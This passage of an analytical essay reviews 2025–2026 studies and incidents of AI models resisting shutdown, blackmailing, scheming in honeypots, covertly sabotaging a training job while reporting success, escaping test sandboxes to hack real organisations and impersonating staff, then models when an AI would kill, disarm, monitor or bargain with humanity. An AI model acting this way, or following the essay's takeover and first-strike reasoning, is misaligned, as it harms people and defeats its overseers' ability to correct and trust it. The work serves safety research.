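Other models behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 3.6 cancelled the alert in 93% of runs, but the chart shows no visible rate for its successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-4.5 Preview cancelled it in 7%, and Llama 4 Maverick resorted to blackmail in 12%. DeepSeek-R1 let someone die more often than it resorted to blackmail, which is hard to explain if each model has a fixed level of ruthlessness. The details of the scenario seem to matter a great deal.

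These rates come from running the same story repeatedly, so they measure how reliably a model does something in that story and are very weak evidence of how often it would happen in a real office. Anthropic itself called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived". According to Sluijs, blackmail was the only way the model could prevent the shutdown. This seriously limits what the results can show about the self-defence argument, whose fifth premise is that acting against people is the *best* response available. The test gave the model no real chance to show whether it would have argued its case or made an offer instead.

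The story also reads like fiction, because a computer about to be switched off discovers a secret about the person with the switch. A model that has learned from many stories might continue this one in the obvious way. That makes the result weaker evidence of a lasting desire, but it isn't very reassuring, because an agent playing the villain would still send the emails if it had access to a real account.

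Anthropic also ran a version that kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals, and many models still resorted to blackmail. The replacement would presumably have continued the same work, so this version is the study's closest test of whether models value their own continuation. But here too the models may have been following the conventions of fiction, since readers expect the computer in such a story to want to survive. The study shows that many 2025 models would act against a person in at least one simulated setting, but it doesn't establish why.

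Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have criticised this whole line of work. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare research on AI scheming (covertly pursuing goals that developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They think the ape researchers read too many human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for, and they urge scheming researchers to avoid the same mistakes. The criticism applies quite well to the blackmail study when people treat it as proof of a survival instinct. The remedy is to change one thing at a time and see whether the behaviour changes, which later studies do more often.

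Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by the earlier study's lead author, that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. This is encouraging, but the tests have been public since 2025, so a model that now passes them may have become safer in general or may just have learned to handle that kind of scenario.

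### Interrupted work

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a much simpler test. Models worked through a series of simple questions, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would start a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled or avoided the shutdown. Even with an explicit instruction to leave the shutdown mechanism alone, the rate of resistance reached 97% in the worst case.

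The wording and position of the instructions both made a large difference. The models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before any user message. This surprised the researchers, because a model should, if anything, take those instructions more seriously.

The obstacle in this test is a script rather than a person, so the results can't show that the model treats anyone as an enemy. Whether they show self-preservation is more disputed. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the same set-up and concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team stated clearly that complying with shutdown came first, the model stopped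 resisting. A model that cared about its own survival would presumably have kept resisting at least some of the time.

That is good evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but unclear instructions may not explain all the resistance to shutdown. The original prompt was already fairly clear. A person who had agreed to hand over their pen when asked would not usually hide it to finish a quiz. Palisade had also tried a prompt saying that allowing the shutdown should take priority over any other instruction. Such prompts reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed.

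Another reply accepts DeepMind's explanation but points out that a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish its task is following the reasoning that the self-defence argument attributes to a misaligned AI, except that its goal came from a prompt. This seems right, and it supports the third and fourth premises, that interference can hurt an AI's chances of achieving its goal and that the AI can understand this. But it doesn't show that any model has acquired an unintended goal of its own.

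Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers do a lot to prevent it. He doubts that they would resist even when doing so would cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks most of the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. A quiz question is a poor test of whether a model would cause a catastrophe to avoid shutdown, because a model that keeps working on it has no reason to expect that anyone will be hurt.

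The largest test on 2026 models is set in more ordinary work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted a request to stop into records of agents doing programming tasks. They used fifty cases from each of two standard benchmarks and fifty from a set of real conversations between developers and a coding agent. For each case, they tried six wordings of the request at ten points in the work on seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from the trusted operator.

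Overall, the models failed to comply in about 2% of tests. The rate was 0.8% on one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on the real conversations and 3.6% on the other benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2. The team also tried the requests without any way to check them, and separately planted fake requests in files that the agents read while working, where the right response was to ignore them. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

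| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped by a planted fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

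Fable 5 kept working in nearly a quarter of tests when requests to stop were unsigned. It always stopped when genuine requests were signed, and it almost never stopped for a fake one, so much of its apparent resistance was probably caution about who was asking. A low resistance rate has little value if an agent achieves it by obeying everyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine request but also stopped for most of the fake ones, so anyone who could insert a line into its files could halt its work.

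Some models carried on after confirming that a request to stop was genuine. On the real conversations, 61% of the failures came after a successful check. The most common stated reason there, at 26%, was that the task came first. When a message told Kimi K3 that its budget was nearly gone and that it must stop at once, it took this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A wish to keep running was not among the main categories of stated reasons, although a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

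Comparing the six wordings gives a better clue. In all three collections, the models were most likely to stop when the message said that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the changes. A cancellation removes the point of carrying on for a model that wants to finish its work, but not for one that values its own continuation. The pattern therefore favours the view that these models were trying to finish their work, though a cancellation may also just be a clearer message than the others.

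This study couldn't detect every kind of resistance. The agents had no influence over whether a request arrived, so an agent that would have charmed its operator into never sending one would still get a perfect score. As in Palisade's test, all the goals came from the tasks, and Biyani and colleagues say that an agent with misaligned goals from its training might resist more. They also asked two other models to judge whether the records looked like tests. The judges put the probability above 90% for the benchmark records and at 79% for the real conversations with the shutdown exchange included, about the same as for genuine use in a separate sample. So the real conversations may be a better guide to how agents behave when they don't suspect a test.

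### Giving a model something to protect

Ordinary tasks don't give a model a goal that clashes with what people want, so other researchers have supplied one to look for resistance. A honeypot is a realistic opportunity for a model to misbehave with an apparent chance of getting away with it. Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, put honeypots into coding work on Google's own safety research. Gemini models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to pursue goals or to think about their situation, or gave them a hidden goal.

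Another Google DeepMind study, *AutoHoney*, varied the models' goals. The researchers gave several models a conflicting goal through instructions or documents, then planted opportunities to scheme in four working codebases. Models schemed more when they had such a goal, when it was under greater threat and when their task was broader. Urgency and the content of the goal made little difference. The goals of promoting mechanical pencils and funding libraries both led to substantial scheming.

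This study is probably the closest experimental support for Omohundro's claim that very different goals lead to similar behaviour, but it supports only half of his argument. The researchers gave the models their goals, and a model told to care about pencils above all else may take this as permission to misbehave or as a role to play. The study can show that a threatened goal makes current models more likely to act against oversight, but not how often training produces such a goal by accident.

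Google's latest results are more encouraging. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the company's new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. A model may pass such a test because it is safe, because it had no goal worth protecting, or because it recognised the test. In *AutoHoney*, models that recognised a test usually schemed less, with some notable exceptions. Bostrom's treacherous turn describes this problem. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence when the model has little reason to think anyone is watching.

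Lynch and colleagues caution that the model's written reasoning may not faithfully record why it acted, which limits what we can learn from reading it. DeepMind's explanation of the Palisade results relies partly on written reasoning, but its better evidence is that the behaviour stopped when the instructions changed.

In the 2026 follow-up to the blackmail study, Lynch and colleagues tested how a model behaves when it objects to something on what look like moral grounds. The model acts as an agent at an AI company whose researchers plan to train away some of a model's capacity to describe its own internal states. The agent has already objected, and the project lead has overruled it and limited what it can post. In one trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the training job openly, the team would probably restart it. "The key, then, is to intervene subtly," it wrote. It secretly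 altered the job so that the change had no effect, then reported a routine success. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked very direct questions.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, though many of them interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these rates don't rank the models fairly. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion mattered.

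Even so, that transcript matches more of the self-defence argument than anything in Palisade's trials does. The model predicted that people would undo what it did and planned around them. But its behaviour doesn't fit neatly as either task completion or survival, because it sabotaged its assigned task to protect a capacity of the model in training. It also did nothing to harm the project lead, and treated her as an obstacle to get past rather than an enemy.

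Researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes acted to save other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers suggest that models may have picked up a human habit of protecting others, or a general dislike of harming other agents. If so, some of what looks like self-preservation could be a misguided attempt to protect others. The motive may not matter much to an operator, since the model that should stop is still running.

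### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that reached beyond the laboratory, though not in the way the experiments had anticipated. During an evaluation, several of its models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI shut down the research prototype involved, which it had never planned to release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of that kind.

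A day before the disclosure, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a related problem. Staff had been trying out a model trained for long tasks, and its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access because its tests had not caught some kinds of failure the model showed. This fits the earlier point that longer tasks give an AI more reason to deal with obstacles, although a model can persist without calculating whether humans will interfere.

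*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found six, in three separate incidents, in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercises.

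Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated. An unreleased research model worked out that its target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and regards the episode as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later found a fourth incident. According to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*, in each case a single copy of Claude was working on its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it did.

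Anthropic has an obvious interest in this reading, though it has asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, to review the incidents with access to all the transcripts. The reading seems to fit the research model, and Mythos 5 up to a point. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model kept attacking what it knew to be a real company, though in two runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. But nobody was trying to stop Claude in these incidents, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusion. The incidents are worrying evidence of what agents will do to complete a task, but not of how they treat a person who gets in their way.

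A test in November did include people who got in the way. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, told about 40 agents running Gemini 4 Argon to obtain the official answers to benchmark questions that did not exist, and never to stop or give up. 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) reports that the agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the non-profit research group behind the benchmark. Epoch AI's staff opened a channel for the agents to write to them and received 487 messages in three hours, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees. When the researchers blocked the agents' access, the agents looked for other ways in and shared what they learned with one another.

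The agents deceived real people and kept going after people had blocked them, which is close to what the self-defence argument predicts. But they had been told never to give up, and the task couldn't be completed honestly. The test shows how far a current model may go when it takes such an order literally. It isn't evidence that the agents cared about their own survival, and impersonating someone to get a file doesn't require treating them as an enemy.

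The nearest thing to an attack on a person happened outside a test. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous coding agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When the volunteer who maintained it rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. The volunteer was a real person, unlike the engineer in Anthropic's simulation. However, this is a single anecdote, of the kind Summerfield and colleagues warn about, and the agent was trying to get its code accepted rather than to stay switched on.

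## Killing, containing or avoiding people who pose a threat

The coding agent that turned on matplotlib's maintainer could do nothing worse to him than insult him publicly. An AI far more powerful than all of humanity would have many more options, and the fifth premise of the self-defence argument is that acting against people would be its best one. To test that premise alone, suppose the AI sees people only as a threat. It doesn't care about their welfare or want their atoms or land. It fears only that they will damage it, switch it off or build something that could do either.

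| Option | Cost and speed for a very strong AI | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | Fast if the first attack works, but the AI loses anything people could do for it | None from people, if nobody survives |
| Disarm people by taking their weapons, chips and laboratories | Fast, but the AI must act almost everywhere at once | People keep their knowledge and could rebuild |
| Monitor them | Starts quickly and never ends | A plot that the monitors miss |
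| Deceive them | Cheap and immediate | Someone finds out, or developers who suspect nothing replace the AI anyway |
| Deter them with threats | Cheap until someone ignores a threat | People who don't believe the threat or don't care |
| Pay them | Slow to negotiate, though the price may be small | Any group that breaks the deal |
| Move away | Slow, because the AI must build new industry elsewhere | People are free to build a rival |
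| Ignore them | Free | All of it |

Several of these options work better together. An AI could deceive people while it was weak, then take their weapons and computers and monitor them afterwards. Paying or threatening people wouldn't be enough, however large the payment or threat, because no one can make a promise on behalf of all humanity. Even if every government accepted the AI's terms, one secret laboratory that didn't would still be a danger, so the AI would have to monitor everyone anyway. Moving to the asteroid belt wouldn't remove the threat either, because the people left on Earth would still know how to build AI. The serious alternative to killing people is therefore to disarm and monitor them.

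### Why killing might be safer

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that a superintelligence could have reason to fear people even though humanity alone might have no chance against it. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second could be a real opponent. The first AI could design everything it owns to withstand an attack by an unknown equal, or it could watch people closely enough to catch every such project, even as clever people tried to fool the monitors. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than either. MIRI likewise expects a superintelligence to permanently get rid of all its rivals if there is an easy way to do so.

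According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can launch nuclear weapons. A warhead could destroy a data centre however clever the software inside was. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and very few people in them can order a launch. If warheads were its only worry, an AI would do better to disable them than to attack eight billion people, especially since attacking everyone would be most likely to provoke a launch.

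The threat of a rival AI is harder to locate because the knowledge needed to build one is spread among many people, but building one also takes a great many chips. A commenter under Soares's post argues that an AI could easily confiscate the chips without killing anyone, so there would be few situations in which it killed people *only* to prevent a second AI. Another commenter suggests that the AI could destroy all human technology, since eight billion people without it would not build a superintelligence any time soon. That commenter concedes that this might kill most people anyway, because most need a global supply chain to stay alive.

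How much an AI would have to take from people to disarm them depends on how much hardware a rival superintelligence needs. If a rival needs an enormous data centre, the AI could take away the data centres and leave people their hospitals and tractors. If better methods let a superintelligence run on a roomful of ordinary computers, the AI would have to take far more to be safe.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, start from self-preservation instead of rivalry. An AI trying to preserve itself would want to end its dependence on people and then stop them from ever disabling it. Killing everyone is the extreme case, and it would guarantee that humans posed no further threat. But the AI could take both of the earlier steps without killing anyone. How much the guarantee adds depends on how dangerous people would still be after those steps,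 so this is a stronger argument for taking control than for killing.

### What permanent policing would cost

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed Soares's comparison in the comments. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to control humanity and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble. A trillionth of the world's annual economic output is about $100. Christiano doesn't show how he reached these figures, so they are best read as a judgement about how far such a civilisation would outmatch humanity.

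Carl Shulman suggested that each person could have several superintelligent AI police, which could also run the local machinery and help maintain a kind of retirement home for humanity. He thought the police would not use much energy compared with human bodies.

A rough calculation supports him, provided the AI has spread beyond Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use about 0.8 trillion watts. If the police used the same amount of power, they would need about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, but nearly a quarter of the world's current electricity. An AI that still depended on the human power grid would have to use less power, perhaps by watching chip factories instead of individuals.

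Soares also doubts that monitoring would work, since people would try to get round it. But killing everyone takes much of the same skill, because the AI would have to find every submarine crew and every remote farm. If it could do that, it could also find people to monitor them. It would also have plenty of time to think. MIRI's minimum picture of superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists working at 10,000 times human speed. At that speed, every hour that human plotters spent would give the AI more than a year to work out what they were doing.

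A better reason to prefer killing is that the AI would have to do it only once, whereas it would have to monitor people forever. If people had a one-in-a-million chance each year of evading the monitoring and building a successful rival, their chance of doing so at least once in a million years would be about 63%. But the yearly risk would probably fall, because the AI would keep getting stronger while the people under guard would not. If the risk halved every year, the total risk over all time would be about twice the risk in the first year.

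The same point applies to the rival. One commenter under the post argues that a superintelligence would be much better than humans at building the next one, so anything people built later would be far behind. After another reader objected, the commenter conceded that latecomers could catch up if AI ability levels off soon after it passes the human level, and that the first AI would then have good reason to worry about them. So Soares's argument is strongest if superintelligence is only modestly superhuman, which is not how he and Yudkowsky usually picture it.

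Suppose Christiano's figures are right and policing people leaves a one-in-a-billion risk. An AI that cares only about its own safety would still kill everyone if that reduced the risk further without using more resources. But fear would be an extremely weak motive at that level of risk, so almost any other consideration could outweigh it. Christiano himself thinks that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would then decide the matter.

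Soares answered that he hadn't thought much about the question and had written the post to collect basic points. He didn't dispute Christiano's estimate of the resources policing would take, but he thought it unlikely that humanity would survive confined to the solar system with only simple technology. Even survival would not be a happy ending, since the people in Shulman's retirement home would be disempowered.

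### Jellyfish, bees and plankton

Another argument that a misaligned AI might not kill people is based on how humans treat much weaker species. People could probably wipe out a great many jellyfish if they made it a priority, but swimmers find it easier to get out of the water. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, and they hardly think about plankton. If these cases are typical, a misaligned AI would be more likely to avoid people, cooperate with them or ignore them than to exterminate them. Greater ability would not necessarily change this, because it would make avoiding people or working with them easier, as well as killing them.

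The point about ability is fair, since the more powerful side doesn't always destroy the weaker one. Anyone who predicts that it will must explain why killing would serve it better than the alternatives. The comparison with animals is less convincing.

People can avoid jellyfish stings by staying out of the sea. The danger is small, and no jellyfish will ever build a new species that can take over the land. In Soares's scenario, the threat to the AI is an opponent that could grow until it matched the AI, and distance is little protection against that.

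The eradication of smallpox is closer to what Soares has in mind. In the 1970s, health workers tracked down the last outbreaks rather than go on vaccinating each new generation, partly so that everyone could then stop vaccinating. This resembles the reason Soares gives for an AI to prefer killing people to monitoring them endlessly. However, two laboratories still keep samples of the virus, because governments believe they can contain it there. Smallpox was also killing about two million people a year when the final campaign began, and vaccinating everyone was expensive. The comparison therefore suits an AI that people can still hurt badly and for which monitoring them takes substantial resources, but it suits Christiano's AI much less well.

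People protect bees because bees do work that is hard to get done any other way. Humans might be even more useful to an AI, since it could tell them what it wanted. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Its Favorite Things*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. MIRI gives the example of scientific research, where an AI could employ people but would do better to build more computers and run more copies of itself. This is hard to dispute for a very strong AI. It might still have a few jobs for humans, but those jobs would protect only as many people as the work required.

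How people treat plankton is a poor guide to how an AI would treat a threat, because plankton don't threaten anyone. An AI that paid people as little attention as people pay plankton would already have decided that people were harmless. Being ignored also isn't much protection, since people clear orangutans' forests without considering the orangutans.

Counting species that coexist with humans is also misleading, because the examples are mostly species that still exist. Most of those never competed seriously with people, so thousands of harmless sea creatures are weak evidence of what happens to a rival. One of the few more relevant cases is that of other human species. About 100,000 years ago several human species lived on Earth, and some besides ours made tools and used fire. Only ours is left, which is not encouraging, although researchers disagree about why the others disappeared and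 our ancestors may not have killed them.

Bengio and colleagues prefer to compare AI to an invasive species. A predator needs its prey, but an invader can take over a native species' niche and leave it with a smaller role, or none. Developers design AI to do work that people do, so they are deliberately putting it in our niche. This is a better comparison than jellyfish, but a native species suffers because it loses a competition, and the invader need not see it as a threat. The comparison therefore gives more reason to expect AI to displace people than to kill them out of fear. It also leaves out that humans, unlike a native species, build and train the invader and have some chance to influence what it wants.

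### Why a weaker AI may have more reason to kill

Suppose an AI has just seized control. If it disarms and monitors people, there is a 10% chance that they overthrow it. If it tries to kill them, there is a 2% chance that the attack goes wrong and it loses power. Killing therefore lowers its risk by eight percentage points. Now suppose the AI is so much more capable that both risks are a thousand times smaller, at 0.01% and 0.002%. Killing is still safer, but by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the choice makes almost no difference to the AI's chance of keeping power.

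The weaker AI may also lack the means to contain people rather than kill them. Monitoring billions of people takes sensors, robots and working communications everywhere, and the AI must keep them running while people try to break them. An engineered virus would need much less equipment. A weak AI could therefore find mass killing easier than policing, just as a small gang of robbers might shoot a guard whom a larger gang would tie up and watch.

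Two of Christiano's reasons for expecting weaker AI systems to kill a lot of people during a takeover concern the danger people pose to them. The systems might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. Or they might find it hard to be sure that people were no longer dangerous without killing them. Neither reason requires the AI to kill everyone. An AI that carried out a threat would want survivors who were frightened enough to give in.

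An AI with little chance of winning a conflict with humans would do better to wait until it is stronger, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, and Bengio and colleagues also expect this. The motive to kill should therefore be strongest in AIs of intermediate strength, which could plausibly win but couldn't easily keep people under control afterwards. Such an AI might also have more to gain from a deal than from a war.

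An AI may also have to contend with other AIs, and one that could quickly defeat humanity might still be evenly matched with a rival. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Developing a few days faster would add little to the total resources available to AIs, but it could give one of them a much larger share. In such a race, an AI might not slow down to keep the Earth habitable. Most of the people killed would be bystanders, though people could also become a threat again if a rival AI gave them weapons or computers.

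### An AI that still needs people

Data centres need electricity, and people run the power stations, repair the lines and make the replacement parts. If an AI killed everyone before it had machines to do this work, it would probably stop running soon afterwards. Until it has those machines, it has a strong reason to keep at least some people alive.

It could still gain a lot of power in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI that depended on human labour might secretly influence leaders and public opinion, pay people or companies to work for it, or hack critical infrastructure. Getting the money may not be difficult. AI Frontiers reports that a language model posting on X as @Truth_Terminal asked for funds to hire a server and ended up with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency through donations from its audience. Running a power grid through hired workers who didn't know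 their employer's plans would be much harder, but an AI that had made itself useful might not need to hire anyone. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself either indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively.

The fictional story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows this pattern. According to SuperSummary, an AI called Sable copies itself out of its developer's control, earns money from scams and freelance work, and sabotages AI companies that might build a rival. It then releases a virus that causes cancer and kills a tenth of humanity. Three years later, it becomes a superintelligence and kills everyone who is left because it wants the Earth's matter, which it turns into factories, solar panels and space probes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer only the ending as a prediction.

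Dependence wouldn't protect everyone equally. An AI would need engineers, miners and electricians, but not all eight billion people, and it could force people to work instead of paying them. The protection would also weaken as robots improved, and companies have strong commercial reasons to improve them. Bengio and colleagues expect any deal with a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI could take over without help.

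Waiting is risky for the AI too, because its developers may replace it first. Suppose it has a 30% chance of seizing control now, while it still relies on human workers, and would have a 90% chance in three years, once robots could do their jobs. If there is a 20% chance each year that developers replace it, it has about a 51% chance of lasting three years. Waiting then gives it a 46% chance of success, which is better than acting now. If the yearly chance of replacement is 40%, waiting succeeds only 19% of the time, so the AI does better to act immediately.

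Bengio and colleagues also argue, without numbers, that an AI that expects to be replaced by a new version may act against people even when it is unsure of winning. They suggest that developers could fake a replacement, very carefully and in an isolated environment, to see whether an AI reveals that it is misaligned. In the example, replacing systems more often also helps people by cutting the AI's best chance of taking over from 46% to 30%. But it does so by provoking an early attempt from a weaker AI, which may have more reason to kill than a stronger one would have had later.

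## Bargaining and war between humans and AI of comparable power

An AI that might lose a war against humanity has a reason to look for an alternative to fighting, and so do humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, nevertheless expect both sides to attack under present law. They hope to prevent the war by giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have. Their argument is about AI of moderate power, which could win the war but can't be sure of it, because people can reliably control a much weaker AI and no law would restrain a much stronger one.

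### Why both sides would attack

The model is a game between two players, humans and AIs, who each choose between attacking the other and ignoring it. A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutting it down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is any attempt to stop humans from pursuing theirs. Ignoring the other side means getting on with one's own projects. The payoffs are in arbitrary units:

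| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

Peace produces the highest total payoff. But if the AI expects humans to leave it alone, it gets 3,000 by leaving them alone and 5,000 by attacking. If it expects them to attack, it gets nothing by leaving them alone and 1,000 by attacking. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

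The order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attack yields more than peace, and that attacking is better than being attacked. They accept that other games might describe the situation, but chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Current law pushes both sides towards this game because it treats an AI system as its owner's property. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would do better with a replacement that shares 80%. Courts and police would support the owner if the AI resisted, so the AI faces opposition from far more people than the owner's staff. Threats of punishment don't deter the AI, because it already expects to lose everything.

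An AI that doesn't mind being replaced has no reason to fight, so the game applies only if the earlier premises of the self-defence argument hold.

### Why a promise not to switch the AI off fails

An obvious remedy is a law against deleting an AI or changing its goals. The owner could still make it work almost entirely on the owner's projects, which Salib and Goldstein call exploiting it. With their first set of payoffs, this law prevents war. The AI gets 1,500 if it obeys and only 1,000 if it rebels. Humans get 3,500 if they exploit it and only 3,000 if they leave it alone. But people are safe only while they exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

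Small changes to the numbers end this peace. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans must give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which leaves them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave it alone and get 3,000, but then the AI would do better to attack.

The promise is also hard to believe. Humans give something up by keeping it, and they can always repeal the law. If they expect AI to become stronger, they have a reason to break their word early, while they can still win. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

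### Trade instead of promises

A contract not to attack each other would fail too, because if the AI attacked and won, there might be no court left to enforce the contract. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose ordinary contracts that are small enough for courts to handle. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. The AI would need the right to own property, or anyone could take its earnings. It would also need the right to sue people who damaged it, or they could make it work for little in return by threatening to destroy it.

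In the revised game, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading until one of them attacks. A one-sided attack is still worth 5,000, but 1,667 deals earn each side 5,001. Trade makes both sides richer, unlike a promise not to delete the AI, which benefits the AI at human expense.

This arithmetic gives a deal in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that discounting later deals would generally just mean that more of them were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If trade has a 0.1% chance of collapsing after each deal, the whole series is worth only 3,000 on average, however long it might last. Similarly, an AI that sees a 10% chance of collapse each year has reason to choose trade over attack only if a year's trade is worth at least a tenth of what it expects to gain by attacking.

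Even if trade is worth more than conquest, an AI that expects humans to attack still does better to attack them. How confident it must be that they will trade depends on the value of trade:

| Value of lasting trade to the AI | How sure it must be that humans will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

So the rights would make peace possible but wouldn't guarantee it, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant them early. People could simply exploit a weak AI, so giving it rights would mean giving up that advantage and would show that they were serious about trading. Salib and Goldstein think people can still reliably control current systems, which fits with OpenAI being able to shut down the prototype that broke out of its test environment.

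There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But both examples involve trade between humans, and even that doesn't always keep the peace. Germany was Russia's largest trading partner when the two countries went to war in 1914.

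### A deal that beats war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a model that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys things that both sides want, so both should be able to do better by agreeing on a division that reflects their chances of winning. This makes it puzzling that wars happen.

Suppose humans and an AI are competing for 100 units of resources. The winner of a war takes everything, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. If both sides think the AI has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 60 − 10 = 50 units from war, and humans expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the AI between 50 and 70 units is better for both sides than war. This range is 20 units wide because the two sides together would lose 20 units by fighting.

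Peace looks much easier here than in the prisoner's dilemma, mainly because the example assumes that both sides will keep their deal. But if striking first added 15 percentage points to either side's chance of winning, the AI would expect 65 units from a surprise attack, and humans would expect 45 from theirs. Those total 110, so no division of 100 units can satisfy both, and each side has a reason to break any agreement before the other does.

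### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Now suppose that striking first brings no advantage, but the AI believes it has a 70% chance of winning, while humans put the AI's chance at 40%. The AI expects 60 from war and won't accept less. Humans expect 50, so they will leave the AI at most 50. No deal is acceptable to both, even though at least one side must be wrong about the odds. With these costs, there is no deal whenever the AI's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points above the human estimate.

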